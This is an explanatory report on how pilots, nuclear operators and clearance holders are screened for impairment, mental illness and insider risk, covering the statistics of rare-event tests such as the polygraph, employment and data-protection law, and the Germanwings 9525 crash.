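# Screening and Monitoring Safety-Critical Operators for Mental-Health and Insider Risk

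## What operators are screened for, and how

A safety-critical operator is a person whose error, incapacity or deliberate act at work can directly cause serious harm to others. Examples include airline pilots, train drivers, control-room staff at nuclear power stations and soldiers who handle nuclear weapons. People with access to state secrets also count, though the harm they cause may take longer to appear. Employers and regulators check these people, both before and after they start work, for illness, drink and drug use, and signs that they might turn against the organisation. AI companies now face a similar problem with staff who have access to their models, and with AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a browser, code or accounts).

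Screening means checking everyone in a group at set times, whether or not anybody has a specific concern, as in a pilot's periodic medical. Monitoring means continuing to observe people at work between those checks. Much of both is meant to establish fitness for duty, meaning whether someone is physically and mentally able to do the job safely now. Because fitness depends on current condition, a reactor operator with well-treated depression may be fit today while a colleague with a spotless medical record and two hours' sleep is not.

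An insider is anyone with authorised access to a facility, system or information. The word used to carry an accusation. Until 2023 Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which advises organisations on personnel security, kept it for people who exploited their access or meant to. In May of that year NPSA dropped the malice from its definition and applied the word to everyone who has such access or once had it, on the ground that staff also do damage without intending any. Insider risk, accordingly, is the chance that an insider causes harm through that access, on purpose or not. (Older writing often means only the malicious sort. Schouten (2019), in *NC3 INSIDER THREATS*, a survey of the problem in nuclear command systems, cites a count of forty-two different definitions.)

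### Impairment, crisis and betrayal

Talk of "dangerous" operators tends to run together three dangers with different causes.

The most ordinary risk is impairment. An operator who is ill, drunk, drugged or exhausted may make a mistake or fail to act without meaning any harm. Schouten suspects that negligent or impaired insiders are more common at nuclear facilities than malicious ones and could do as much damage. *Secure your team*, from New Zealand's domestic intelligence service (NZSIS), likewise describes insider acts in general as more often unintentional than deliberate. Neither source gives a count, and the NZSIS category of unintentional acts is broad enough to include an employee who opens the door to a stranger with a fake pass.

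Another risk is deliberate harm by a person in crisis, someone who is suicidal, psychotic or overwhelmed by rage and whose job provides the means to kill. The best-known case is the co-pilot who flew a Germanwings airliner into the French Alps in 2015.

Betrayal is deliberate harm for money, grievance, ideology or a foreign state, and people in excellent health may commit it. Motives vary by period and by crime. Schouten reports a 1990 study of 62 insider crimes, prepared for the US Department of Energy, in which money drove 85% of the insiders who conspired with outsiders and 68% of those who acted alone. Most of the others who acted alone did so from emotional disturbance, including anger at the employer. Among American spies, 74% of the 1980s cohort spied for money alone. Between 1990 and 2007 only 7% did, while 57% acted from divided loyalties, so screening mainly for debts suits the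 earlier group better than the later one. Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles* reports that the most frequent motive for sabotaging critical infrastructure was revenge, usually after a bad event at work.

The categories of screening overlap. NZSIS uses a model called the critical pathway, in which a person with a vulnerability experiences a stressful event and starts to behave in worrying ways, and a clumsy response from the organisation makes things worse. The model counts psychiatric disorders among the vulnerabilities. But NZSIS adds that most people on the pathway never become a threat, and anyone who infers harmful intent from a diagnosis alone will be wrong far more often than someone who infers it from the whole pathway.

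*Mental illness and reduction of gun violence and suicide* (Swanson, McGinty and colleagues, 2015) reviews good evidence on this point from population surveys. In a US household survey of 32,653 people, 2.9% of those with a serious mental illness alone had done something violent within a year, compared with 0.8% of people with no mental or substance use disorder. Among people with both a serious mental illness and a drug or alcohol disorder, the figure was 10.0%. In an older survey in three American cities, 4% of all violence was attributable to serious mental illness alone, so lowering ill people's risk to that of everyone else would leave about 96% of the violence in place. Swanson and colleagues also insist that the link is real and criticise advocates who deny it.

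Depression matters most here because an operator can have it and still hold down a demanding job. In *Depression and violence*, Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2015) followed 47,158 Swedish outpatients with depression for about three years. After diagnosis, 3.7% of the men and 0.5% of the women committed a violent crime, compared with 1.2% and 0.2% of matched controls. Violent crime included threats as well as killings. Among depressed men who already had a violent conviction, 12.5% offended again.

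In a larger and newer Swedish study, other factors account for much of the association between depression and violent crime. Tayebi, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Depression and Crime Across Different Neighborhoods in the Swedish General Population*, compared 95,245 young people with depression to five controls each. They found that 3.2% of those with depression were later convicted of a violent crime, compared with 1.1% of the controls. In the most common type of neighbourhood, the odds of a violent conviction were 3.27 times as high with depression. That ratio fell to 1.51 after the researchers adjusted for earlier convictions, substance use disorders and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. In the poorest neighbourhoods, it fell to 1.14, a difference that could be due to chance.

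Psychosis deserves more caution. The 2009 meta-analysis *Schizophrenia and Violence* gives a 0.3% risk of committing homicide for people with schizophrenia and other psychoses, compared with 0.02% for the general population. The risk is about 15 times higher but still small, and it is the same for people with a substance use disorder. None of the studies in the meta-analysis attributed more than about 10% of violent crime to psychosis.

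Mental illness mostly endangers the person who has it. In the cohort that Fazel and colleagues followed, depression tripled the odds of violent crime and raised the odds of suicide nearly sevenfold, though even so fewer than one man in a hundred died by suicide during the study. Suicide is a greater danger to others in a cockpit than in most jobs, because a pilot alone at the controls can kill everyone on board. None of these studies counted such events, and none sampled pilots or reactor operators, who are employed, have passed a selection process and are presumably less violent than the average patient. The percentages therefore don't measure the risk in a cockpit.

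### The checks, in the order an operator meets them

The background check comes first. NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* says its purpose is to confirm who the applicant is, verify their credentials, and find out whether they have concealed anything important. The British government's baseline check covers identity, address, the right to work, unspent criminal convictions and five years of references, with a credit check where the role warrants one. Employers at US nuclear plants also look at an applicant's FBI criminal history, according to *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control* from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body.

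These checks work only if someone recorded the relevant fact and is willing to share it. Former employers may offer little, and foreign records vary in quality and in what local law allows to be released. One of NPSA's cautionary cases is a person who worked as a doctor in Britain for more than two decades without a medical qualification. Record checks also cover only the past. Schouten notes that insiders who acquire a motive after joining seem to outnumber those who arrive with one, so he considers repeat screening and monitoring more important than screening before hiring. A first episode of psychosis may leave no record until the person sees a doctor, a gap that Swanson and colleagues point out in the checks on American gun buyers.

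Some industries, including US nuclear power, add a psychological assessment, often a long questionnaire and an interview. A competent psychologist can detect a current disorder and some lasting traits if the applicant answers candidly, but applicants have a reason to hide problems because they want the job. Predicting a violent act is much harder. Swanson and colleagues calculate that a clinician who predicted violence for everyone with both a serious mental illness and a substance use disorder would be wrong nine times out of ten, and sabotage or mass murder at work is far rarer than the violence in their surveys. The central lesson of the 2003 polygraph review is how badly a test performs when what it looks for is rare. Other proposed methods would identify malicious insiders by their language or their fit to a behavioural profile, but Schouten considers the efficacy of these methods unproven.

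The medical examination works well for conditions with physical signs, such as failing eyesight or an irregular heartbeat. For depression or suicidal thinking, the doctor has little to measure and must rely on conversation and the patient's records. According to Schouten, repeat screening works only where the people who conduct it can see the relevant files, including medical ones, and know how to interpret them.

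Screening therefore depends heavily on self-declaration. Operators fill in forms about diagnoses, medicines and treatment, and many must report changes between examinations. Self-declaration is often the only source of information about important matters such as insomnia, a private prescription or thoughts of suicide, and it is the only source that the operator controls completely. Operators who expect an honest answer to end their career have a reason to lie or, worse for safety, to avoid seeing a doctor so that they have nothing to declare.

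Drug and alcohol tests depend much less on candour. US nuclear plants test people before granting access and then at random. The deterrent depends on nobody knowing the date in advance. A laboratory can find only the substances it looks for, within the hours or days that they stay in the body, and the tests don't detect exhaustion. They are also relevant to the risk of violence. Estimates cited by Swanson and colleagues attribute 20 to 25% of violence to alcohol and drug use disorders and 2 to 10% to the psychoses, if the associations are causal. Those figures give an employer worried about violence better reason to look for a drinking problem than for a psychiatric diagnosis.

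Behavioural observation, a duty on supervisors and colleagues to notice and report worrying conduct, covers the long periods between tests. Everyone with unescorted access to the protected area of a US nuclear plant is trained in it. It can pick up changes that no scheduled test would catch. The best-known argument for it is a study of 49 sabotage cases, cited by Schouten, which found that managers or co-workers had observed worrying behaviour in 97% of them. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a study that starts from saboteurs does not show how many other employees behaved the same way and sabotaged nothing.

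It does show that noticing isn't enough, since the sabotage happened anyway. In a survey at a large energy organisation, which Schouten also cites, staff said they would be less likely to step in when the colleague was senior, when they doubted that a report would stay confidential, and when the reporting procedure was unclear. The main barriers were not being sure they had read the behaviour correctly and not knowing how to respond.

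A report, an incident or the operator's own request can start a triggered assessment, which examines one person for a stated reason. The examiner starts with far more information than in routine screening, and the Swedish figures illustrate why that helps. A depressed man's chance of a violent offence was 3.7%, but it was more than three times as high if he had a violent conviction. Somebody has to raise the concern first, though, and the employer has to act on it fairly, because staff will stop reporting concerns if they regard the assessment as punishment.

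Removing operators from duty takes away their means of doing harm while the facts are unclear, though it does not help detect a problem. It works only to the extent that it ends their access to computer systems as well as buildings. It can also harm operators, who may lose pay, standing and daily company at a bad moment. NZSIS warns that overreaction and underreaction can each push a person further along the pathway. Support from a manager or a referral to a wellbeing service can have the opposite effect.

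The last step is appeal and return. An appeal can correct a mistaken finding if the operator learns the reasons for it and someone other than the original decision-maker reviews them. Returning after treatment requires criteria that a recovered person can meet and a decision within a time that the person can reasonably wait. Colleagues see what happens to people who are removed, and they decide what to disclose on the form accordingly.

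### What the law lets an employer ask

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) limits the medical questions US employers may ask any applicant or employee, with or without a disability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA's employment rules, describes three stages in guidance reprinted in Corada's *Questions and Answers*. Before a job offer, an employer may not ask about disability or require a medical examination. After the offer, it may do both if it treats everyone entering that kind of job alike. Once the person is at work, a medical inquiry must be "job-related and consistent with business necessity".

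Job Accommodation Network's *Medical Inquiry in Response to an Accommodation Request* says an employer can ask medical questions when it has a reasonable belief, based on objective evidence, that a medical condition will impair an employee's ability to do essential parts of the job or cause the employee to pose a "direct threat". Questions can also be justified when an employee requests an adjustment at work or holds a job that affects public safety, such as police officer or firefighter. The federal agency Indian Affairs uses the EEOC's definition of a direct threat, which is a "significant risk of substantial harm even with reasonable accommodation". Neither a diagnosis alone nor a manager's unease meets that test.

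The ADA does not prevent safety-critical employers from giving medical examinations that another federal law requires, such as those for pilots under aviation law. It does not count a test for illegal drugs as a medical examination, but it does count a test for alcohol.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which Britain keeps its own version, places health data in a special category that organisations may not process without a specific exception. *Data protection and workers' health information*, from the British regulator ICO, counts the result of a drug test or a fitness-to-work assessment as health data. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CJEU Rules on Processing of Sensitive Data and Compensation Under the GDPR* summarises a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that, to process such data, an employer needs both an ordinary legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article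 9. One exception covers occupational medicine and the assessment of an employee's working capacity, so European employers can check fitness for duty, but they must be careful about where the result goes.

In an Irish case described in the Data Protection Commission's *Case Studies Disclosure / Unauthorised Disclosure*, a human resources manager asked a clinic for the report on an employee's fitness to work. The clinic wrongly assumed that the employee had consented and sent the full medical data. An employer usually needs to know only whether the person can work, and with what restrictions.

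### Four questions for every industry

Pilots, reactor operators and holders of security clearances live under very different rules, and four questions make the rules comparable.

What is checked? A programme built to find impairment may do nothing about betrayal, whatever its name suggests.

Who learns a screening result matters because a doctor bound by confidentiality, a regulator, a line manager and a security officer can each do different things with it.

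An operator who discloses a problem may miss a week of work or lose their career. Operators decide whether to disclose based on what they expect to happen, even if the official policy is more lenient.

The hardest question to answer is whether screening works. The number of people an employer has turned away or removed shows how often it acts, but not how much harm that prevented, because nobody knows what those people would have done. Years without a disaster prove little where disasters were already rare. Better evidence would come from comparing similar groups under different rules, or from tracking what happened to people the checks flagged and people they cleared. Without such studies, it still helps to know whether operators report problems sooner and get treatment, which researchers can count.

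## How much a test can tell about a rare danger: the 2003 polygraph review

The polygraph, or lie detector, is one of the few tests for malicious insiders whose evidence an outside panel of scientists has reviewed study by study. In 1999 the US Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, began polygraph testing for about 1,300 employees in sensitive posts, and a year later Congress extended it to several thousand more. The department then asked the National Academies to review the science. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), is mostly about spies, but its central argument is arithmetic and applies to any test for a rare danger.

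### What happens in a polygraph examination

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance while a person answers yes-or-no questions. Practitioners don't claim that it detects lies directly. In the format that the Department of Energy used, the examiner asks about the matter at issue, such as whether the employee has passed secrets to anyone. The examiner also asks comparison questions that would make almost anybody uneasy, such as whether they have ever stolen something small from work. The examiner then compares the reactions, because in theory a spy reacts more strongly to the question about secrets and an honest employee to the one about theft. But an honest employee who fears a false accusation can produce the same pattern as a spy.

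Much of the examination is conversation. Beforehand, the examiner may try to convince the employee that the machine will catch any lie, sometimes with a deceptive demonstration. If a question then produces a strong reaction, the examiner asks what might explain it, and the employee may admit to something. The result therefore comes partly from interrogation. Another format, which asks about details that only a culprit would know, has a better scientific rationale according to its supporters, but it doesn't suit routine screening, where there is no known event to ask about.

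### How accurate the studies found it

The National Research Council's committee found 57 studies good enough to use. Fifty were laboratory reports covering 3,099 examinations, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers. The other seven drew on 582 tests from the files of police forces and polygraph examiners.

These studies drew the line between pass and fail in different places, so the committee compared them with an accuracy index, A, which can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen liar gives a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen truthful person. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The median was 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in the field. These figures are not the share of correct results, which also depends on the cut-off and on how many of the people tested are lying. With a cut-off that failed roughly 10% of truthful people, some experiments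 caught 43% of the liars and others caught all of them.

The committee thought these figures overstate the polygraph's accuracy. Laboratory volunteers had little to lose. The field studies often relied on confessions to establish who was guilty. Suspects who fail the test are more likely to face the questioning that leads to a confession, so a liar who passes may never enter the data. Practitioners argue that real stakes make liars easier to catch, but the committee found no compelling theory or clear evidence for this.

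Almost none of this research concerned screening. Four of the experiments simulated it, and the only field study of real screening was flawed. Screening questions have to be general, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and an employee may not know whether a careless remark to a spouse counts. The agencies also disagreed about what counted as a correct result. Some judged the test by whether it found serious violations, and others by whether it drew out any admission, however minor.

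### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Four quantities determine what a test result means. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous or ill people whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless or healthy people whom it clears. The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the condition or intent the test is meant to detect. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have that condition or intent, so it is the quantity that matters to a person who has just failed.

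The National Research Council's committee imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considered better than anyone could expect in practice. It calculated the results for a strict cut-off, meant to catch most of the spies, and a lenient one, meant to avoid flagging loyal staff. The percentages below are calculated from the committee's counts.

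| | Strict cut-off | Lenient cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 20% |
| Specificity | 84% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Under the strict cut-off, security officers would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight of the ten spies. Under the lenient cut-off, they would investigate only 41 people, but eight of the spies would keep their jobs and have a clean result on file. The lenient cut-off classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone would classify 99.9% correctly.

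Passing the test is also weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. Before the test, one employee in 1,000 is a spy, and among those who pass under the lenient cut-off, about one in 1,245 still is. After hearing from officials at several agencies, including the FBI, the committee believed that many people in the field regarded anyone who passed as cleared. It pointed to Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years. If he had taken three tests during those years, of the kind the FBI was using in 2002, they would probably not have exposed him until he had done considerable damage, even if he had not tried to cheat.

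The general formula takes one step. Write s for sensitivity, c for specificity and b for the base rate. In a group of N people, the test correctly flags s × b × N of them and wrongly flags (1 − c) × (1 − b) × N. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags, N cancels out:

positive predictive value = s × b / [s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b)]

If a larger workforce of 100,000 operators included 10 dangerous ones, a test much better than the polygraph might flag 90% of the dangerous operators and only 1% of the rest. It would catch 9 of the 10, but it would also flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless operators. Only 9 of the roughly 1,009 flagged operators, or about 0.9%, would be dangerous. For at least half of those flagged to be dangerous, the test could wrongly flag no more than 9 harmless operators, which requires a specificity of about 99.99%. No psychological test used at a nuclear plant comes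 near that specificity for detecting saboteurs.

The meaning of a positive polygraph result depends largely on the base rate of guilt among the people tested. The National Research Council's committee considered a test with an accuracy index of 0.80, set to catch half of the liars. Its positive predictive value, the share of people flagged who are actually guilty, is 81% among criminal suspects of whom half are guilty, but 0.4% in a workforce with one spy in 1,000. A detective who finds the polygraph useful and a statistician who finds it hopeless for screening may therefore both be right.

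### What the agencies did next

The committee judged the polygraph's accuracy "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening". The Department of Energy, which had asked for the review, acted on it slowly and in part. Its *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) require applicants for certain high-risk posts to undergo a broader counterintelligence evaluation, and people already in those posts to repeat it every five years. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that the new rule ended polygraph screening done without a specific cause. The department refused to give up the test entirely, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing*. The Code of Federal Regulations of August 2026 still provides for counterintelligence polygraphs and for tests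 about specific events.

The intelligence agencies continued polygraph screening, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that they routinely retest clearance holders every few years. In the Hindustan Times opinion piece *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, a former CIA officer who oversaw vetting writes that agencies have halted clearances over strong reactions to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, even where nobody ever documented disqualifying conduct. The former officer also writes that the 2003 review found the polygraph to be more theatre than fact. That goes further than the committee did, since it found that tests about specific incidents separate liars from truthful people well above chance.

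Since 2025, US agencies have also used polygraphs to find employees who talk to journalists. The Department of Homeland Security, which had long polygraphed its staff, added questions about leaks in March of that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI is the latest agency to deploy polygraph testing in leak investigations*. The FBI confirmed in April that it was testing employees for the same purpose, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025). A former head of an FBI field office told reporters that morale was "in the toilet". By October the Pentagon had drafted a plan to randomly test staff with access to classified information, but The Philadelphia Inquirer said nobody had yet approved it. In August 2026 investigators tested about 50 members of the military's Joint Staff. Swan, Entous and Haberman report in *Pentagon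 subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests* that the questions covered disclosures to the press, including about munitions shortages in the Iran war.

The polygraph is better suited to the Joint Staff tests than to routine screening, because the group was small and at least some questions concerned a particular leak. Even so, suppose one of the 50 was the source and the polygraph performed as it did in the committee's example with an index of 0.80. The source would have an even chance of passing, and five or six innocent officers and officials would fail.

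### Predicting suicide

Spies are too few and too secretive for anyone to measure how well a test finds them. Researchers can measure how well a test predicts suicide, because death records show who died and studies have followed very large groups of patients.

*Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro, Fox and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from half a century and found that single risk factors predicted suicide attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, with no improvement over the period. Questionnaires and other risk scales do somewhat better. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner, McGill and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of 70 papers and found that 5.5% of the patients rated as high risk by the scales later died by suicide.

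Clinicians relying on their own judgement miss most of the patients who later harm themselves. In *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm*, Woodford, Spittal, Milner and colleagues (2019) pooled eight studies with 22,499 assessments. Clinicians had rated only 31% of the patients who later harmed themselves as high risk, and 22% of the patients they rated as high risk later harmed themselves. Most of the patients assessed had just been treated in hospital for self-harm, so the base rate was far higher than in any workforce.

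Statistical models trained on medical records can use large amounts of data, but the low base rate of suicide still limits their predictions. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from studies with more than 14 million participants. Most models had good accuracy by the usual overall measures, but their positive predictive value for death by suicide was mostly 1% or less. Machine learning has not improved prediction much. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal et al., 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering about 35 million records and found that the algorithms had rated as low risk more than half of the people who later died by suicide or came to hospital after harming themselves.

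All this research concerns patients, most of whom had no licence to lose by answering honestly. Pilots and reactor operators have more reason to hide suicidal thoughts, and suicide is rarer among them than among patients on a psychiatric ward, so the same tools should work less well. Predicting that someone will kill other people in the course of a suicide is harder still.

### How often airline pilots have crashed on purpose

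Official investigators have attributed at least four fatal airliner crashes since 1980 to a pilot's deliberate actions. In 1982 the captain of Japan Airlines Flight 350, who was mentally ill, put engines into reverse just before landing in Tokyo, killing 24 people. Moroccan investigators concluded that the captain of Royal Air Maroc Flight 630 deliberately flew it into the ground in 1994, killing 44. The pilots' union rejected this finding. In 2013 someone alone in the cockpit of LAM Mozambique Flight 470, whom Namibian investigators believed to be the captain, set the plane to descend until it hit the ground, killing the 33 people on board. The fourth crash, of Germanwings Flight 9525 in 2015, killed 150.

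Governments disagree about the causes of two more crashes. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the relief co-pilot's control inputs brought down EgyptAir Flight 990 in 1999, but it did not determine why he made them. Egyptian authorities blamed a mechanical fault. Indonesian investigators could not determine why SilkAir Flight 185 crashed in 1997, while the US board thought an intentional act by a pilot best explained the evidence.

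Other cases have no official finding to dispute. Malaysia's 2018 report on Flight MH370, which vanished in 2014, did not establish what happened. Chinese investigators named no cause in their 2023 and 2024 statements on the 2022 China Eastern crash. Press reports have suggested a deliberate act in both, but neither case belongs in a count of official findings. Intent is hard to establish when the only witnesses are dead and the flight recorders are missing or stopped early, and the investigating state may also own the airline.

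The base rate is tiny whichever count is used. Even if only 400,000 people had flown airliners over those decades, which is surely too low, four would be one pilot in 100,000. That is a tenth of the rate in the worked example, so the same excellent test would flag about 1,000 harmless pilots for each dangerous one. Airlines can't ignore the danger, because a single case does so much harm, but dangerous pilots are so rare that precautions which don't require identifying them have an advantage. The National Research Council's committee reached a similar view about spies and welcomed changes at the laboratories that would make espionage harder for anyone.

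### When a weak test is still worth using

Polygraph practitioners have a fair reply to some of this. *Pre-Employment Polygraph Screening* (2009), reprinted in a journal of the polygraph profession, argues that all screening tests make errors, including medical ones, and that expecting perfection is unrealistic. Doctors do routinely use imperfect tests on healthy people. The committee's answer was that medicine seldom looks for anything so rare, and when it does, it has either a far more accurate test or, unlike polygraph screening, a better test to follow up with.

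A second test can greatly increase the share of flagged operators who are dangerous. If the 1,009 flagged operators take another test that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, it flags about 8 of the 9 dangerous operators and 10 of the 1,000 harmless ones, which raises the positive predictive value from 0.9% to about 45%. Repeating the same test adds much less, because someone who failed because of nerves will probably be nervous again. The committee saw good theoretical reasons for testing in stages but found no serious study of it for security screening.

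How people are treated while they wait for the second step matters as much as that step's accuracy. If the second step is a half-hour conversation with a doctor, an employer might reasonably accept a thousand false alarms. At the CIA, it was an investigation that could last for years. A commission on FBI security, quoted by the National Research Council, found that the CIA had once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, with the officers effectively suspended and "a devastating effect on morale". The council's committee advised letting a failed polygraph trigger a detailed inquiry, but never basing a personnel decision on it alone. False positives also do less harm before hiring, when the applicant has no specialised training to waste, although a rejected nuclear physicist loses more than a rejected baggage screener.

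The case for screening is much better when the target is a common, treatable illness. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 operators are depressed, and that a short questionnaire about distress flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. These figures are made up and deliberately unflattering to the test. It would flag 4,000 depressed operators and 9,500 others, so about three in ten of those flagged would be ill, and most of those who were ill could benefit from treatment. Even a mediocre test would therefore be useful for finding depression, although the employer would learn almost nothing from it about who might crash a plane.

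The questionnaire's sensitivity, however, depends on how honestly operators answer. If half of those 4,000 operators hide their symptoms because they expect to lose their job, the questionnaire finds only 2,000 and misses 3,000, while the false alarms stay the same. Spies can likewise try to mislead a polygraph. The National Research Council's committee noted that people can deliberately alter everything the polygraph measures, and worried that those with the most to hide would try hardest to learn how.

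The remaining argument for polygraph screening is deterrence, which doesn't depend on the test's accuracy. The committee thought it likely that screening deters some people from spying or from applying for jobs that require it, and leads others to make admissions. But it found no direct scientific evidence of how large these effects are, and no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with a fake one they believe is real. These effects also weaken as people learn how inaccurate the test is, because they depend on people believing that it works.

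Even if the argument holds for spies, it applies poorly to illness. Someone selling secrets for money may weigh the chance of getting caught, but a pilot who intends to die has little reason to. For depressed operators who want to keep working, the threat of a test is one more reason to avoid doctors.

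## Germanwings Flight 9525 and the European rules that followed

The co-pilot who crashed Germanwings Flight 9525 saw at least six doctors, plus several eye specialists, in the four months before the crash. But he contacted none of the doctors who certify pilots, and he withheld three sick notes from his employer. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. BEA amended the part on his medical history in June 2025.

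### The flight

On 24 March 2015, an Airbus A320 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 144 passengers and six crew. Half an hour into the flight, the captain left the cockpit. Within 30 seconds, the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He had selected the same altitude several times while alone in the cockpit on the flight out that morning, but the autopilot's mode meant that the plane's path did not change. The BEA thinks he may have been rehearsing.

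During the ten-minute descent, civilian controllers called eleven times without an answer. People outside the cockpit used the interphone, knocked, and finally struck the door hard. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators had required cockpit doors that resist gunfire and forced entry. The cabin crew have an emergency code in case the pilots collapse, but a pilot inside can block it because the rule-makers were mainly concerned about an attacker in the cabin.

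### How he kept his medical certificate

An airline pilot in Europe needs a class 1 medical certificate, which pilots of the co-pilot's age renew every year. Aeromedical examiners, who are doctors trained in aviation medicine, issue it. The co-pilot got his first certificate, without restrictions, in April 2008 from the aeromedical centre of Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings and was about to train him.

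That August he became severely depressed. He had suicidal thoughts and made several pacts with his psychiatrist not to kill himself. He began flight school in September and stopped training in November. He took antidepressants from January to July 2009 and had psychotherapy from January to October.

When the co-pilot applied to renew his medical certificate in April 2009, he declared that he had been in hospital, and the Lufthansa aeromedical centre postponed its decision until it had a specialist's opinion. On 10 July his psychiatrist wrote that he was "entirely healthy" and that the treatment had ended. Four days later the centre still refused the certificate and informed the German aviation authority, the Luftfahrt-Bundesamt (LBA). The next day a psychiatrist working for the centre recommended granting it, based on that letter and telephone conversations with the psychotherapist. The centre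 issued the certificate on 28 July, with the condition that it would become invalid if he relapsed into depression.

The co-pilot had stopped taking antidepressants that month, and his psychotherapy continued for another three. The BEA thought the interval may have been too short to confirm that he was stable. German law at the time let the Lufthansa centre decide alone. European rules that took effect in Germany in 2013 would have sent the case to the LBA, which might well have made the same decision, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did in 2010. The FAA first told him that he was not eligible for a private pilot's medical certificate, but issued one after reviewing translated letters from his doctors.

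The Lufthansa centre renewed the co-pilot's certificate seven times between February 2010 and July 2014, and every examiner knew about the depression. The centre's examiners ask pilots how they feel, whether they sleep well and whether they take any medication, and they watch how the pilot behaves. Nothing he said worried them. The waiver did not require a psychiatrist's opinion or more frequent examinations, and no psychiatrist or psychologist took part in the renewals. The condition about relapse therefore worked only if an examiner noticed a relapse during a yearly conversation or the co-pilot reported it himself.

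### Who knew what in March 2015

His last illness seems to have begun in December 2014, five months after the final renewal, when he complained of poor sleep and failing vision. Eye specialists found no physical cause. From mid-February 2015 he saw one doctor after another.

| Date in 2015 | Doctor | What the doctor did | The sick note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Physician B | Signed him off for 8 days | Withheld from Germanwings |
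| 17 February | Physician C | Diagnosed psychosomatic and anxiety disorders, referred him to a psychotherapist and psychiatrist, prescribed a sleeping pill | None |
| 22 February | Physician C | Signed him off for 3 days | He took the leave |
| 24 February | His psychiatrist | Prescribed an antidepressant | None |
| 9 March | Physician D | Signed him off, end date unknown | Withheld |
| 10 March | Physician C | Suspected psychosis and referred him for psychiatric hospital treatment | None |
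| 12 March | Physician C | Signed him off for 19 days | Withheld |
| 16 March | His psychiatrist | Prescribed another antidepressant and sleeping medication | None |
| 18 March | Physician E | Signed him off for 5 days | He took the leave |

The co-pilot's 19-day sick note still had days left when he flew to Barcelona. BEA believes that physician C and the psychiatrist probably knew he was a pilot, and that his doctors probably assumed he would stay at home. His doctors and relatives used their right to refuse interviews, so the investigators had to rely on written records. Most of the experts they consulted thought the records were consistent with a psychotic depressive episode, though no firm diagnosis was possible. The first mention of a possible psychosis in his medical file was by physician C, two weeks before the crash. The file does not support a report by Carrier Management, an insurance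 news site, that he had been diagnosed with psychotic depression four months before the crash.

The co-pilot's employer knew much less. According to HeraldNet's *Germanwings crash*, Lufthansa said afterwards it had known of his earlier depression, while Germanwings said it had not. He worked as a pilot on 35 days between the start of December and the crash, and none of the pilots who flew with him reported a concern. Two pilots may fly together only a few times, so they have less opportunity to observe each other's behaviour than members of a small, steady team.

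The LBA knew that the centre had refused him a certificate in 2009, and his 2014 licence carried a code telling examiners to contact the authority before any renewal. But German privacy rules allowed examiners to send the LBA medical reports only in a form that its staff could not match to a named pilot. Inspectors from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) who visited in July 2014 found that German privacy law was hindering the LBA's oversight of examiners. In any case, nobody told the LBA about his illness in 2015. Neither the authority nor the airline could have stopped him on the day, since everyone who knew he was unfit either had a duty of confidentiality or kept quiet.

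### What he stood to lose

Training a Lufthansa pilot cost about €150,000, of which the trainee paid €60,000. The co-pilot had borrowed about €41,000 of his share. If he became permanently unfit to fly within his first five years, the company's loss-of-licence insurance would make a single payment of €58,799. That roughly matched his share of the training cost but would not replace any of his future income. A better benefit, a form of early retirement, was available only to pilots who were at least 35 and had ten years' service. The co-pilot did not qualify, as he was 27 and had joined Germanwings 15 months before the crash.

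Most Lufthansa pilots bought additional loss-of-licence insurance. The co-pilot had none, and in an email of December 2014 he wrote that the waiver on his medical certificate was making it hard to get. Insurers have an obvious reason to refuse someone with a history of severe depression, but the effect was that a pilot with a known risk of relapse had more to lose by reporting illness than a colleague who had never been ill.

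BEA lists financial concerns among the factors that may have kept the co-pilot silent, along with the probable fear of losing the career he had wanted. It also raises the possibility that his illness had damaged his judgement. The rules rely on pilots to recognise when they are unfit and ground themselves, but a psychotic pilot may be unable to do that, however well insured. Better insurance would most help the far larger number of pilots who are depressed but still think clearly.

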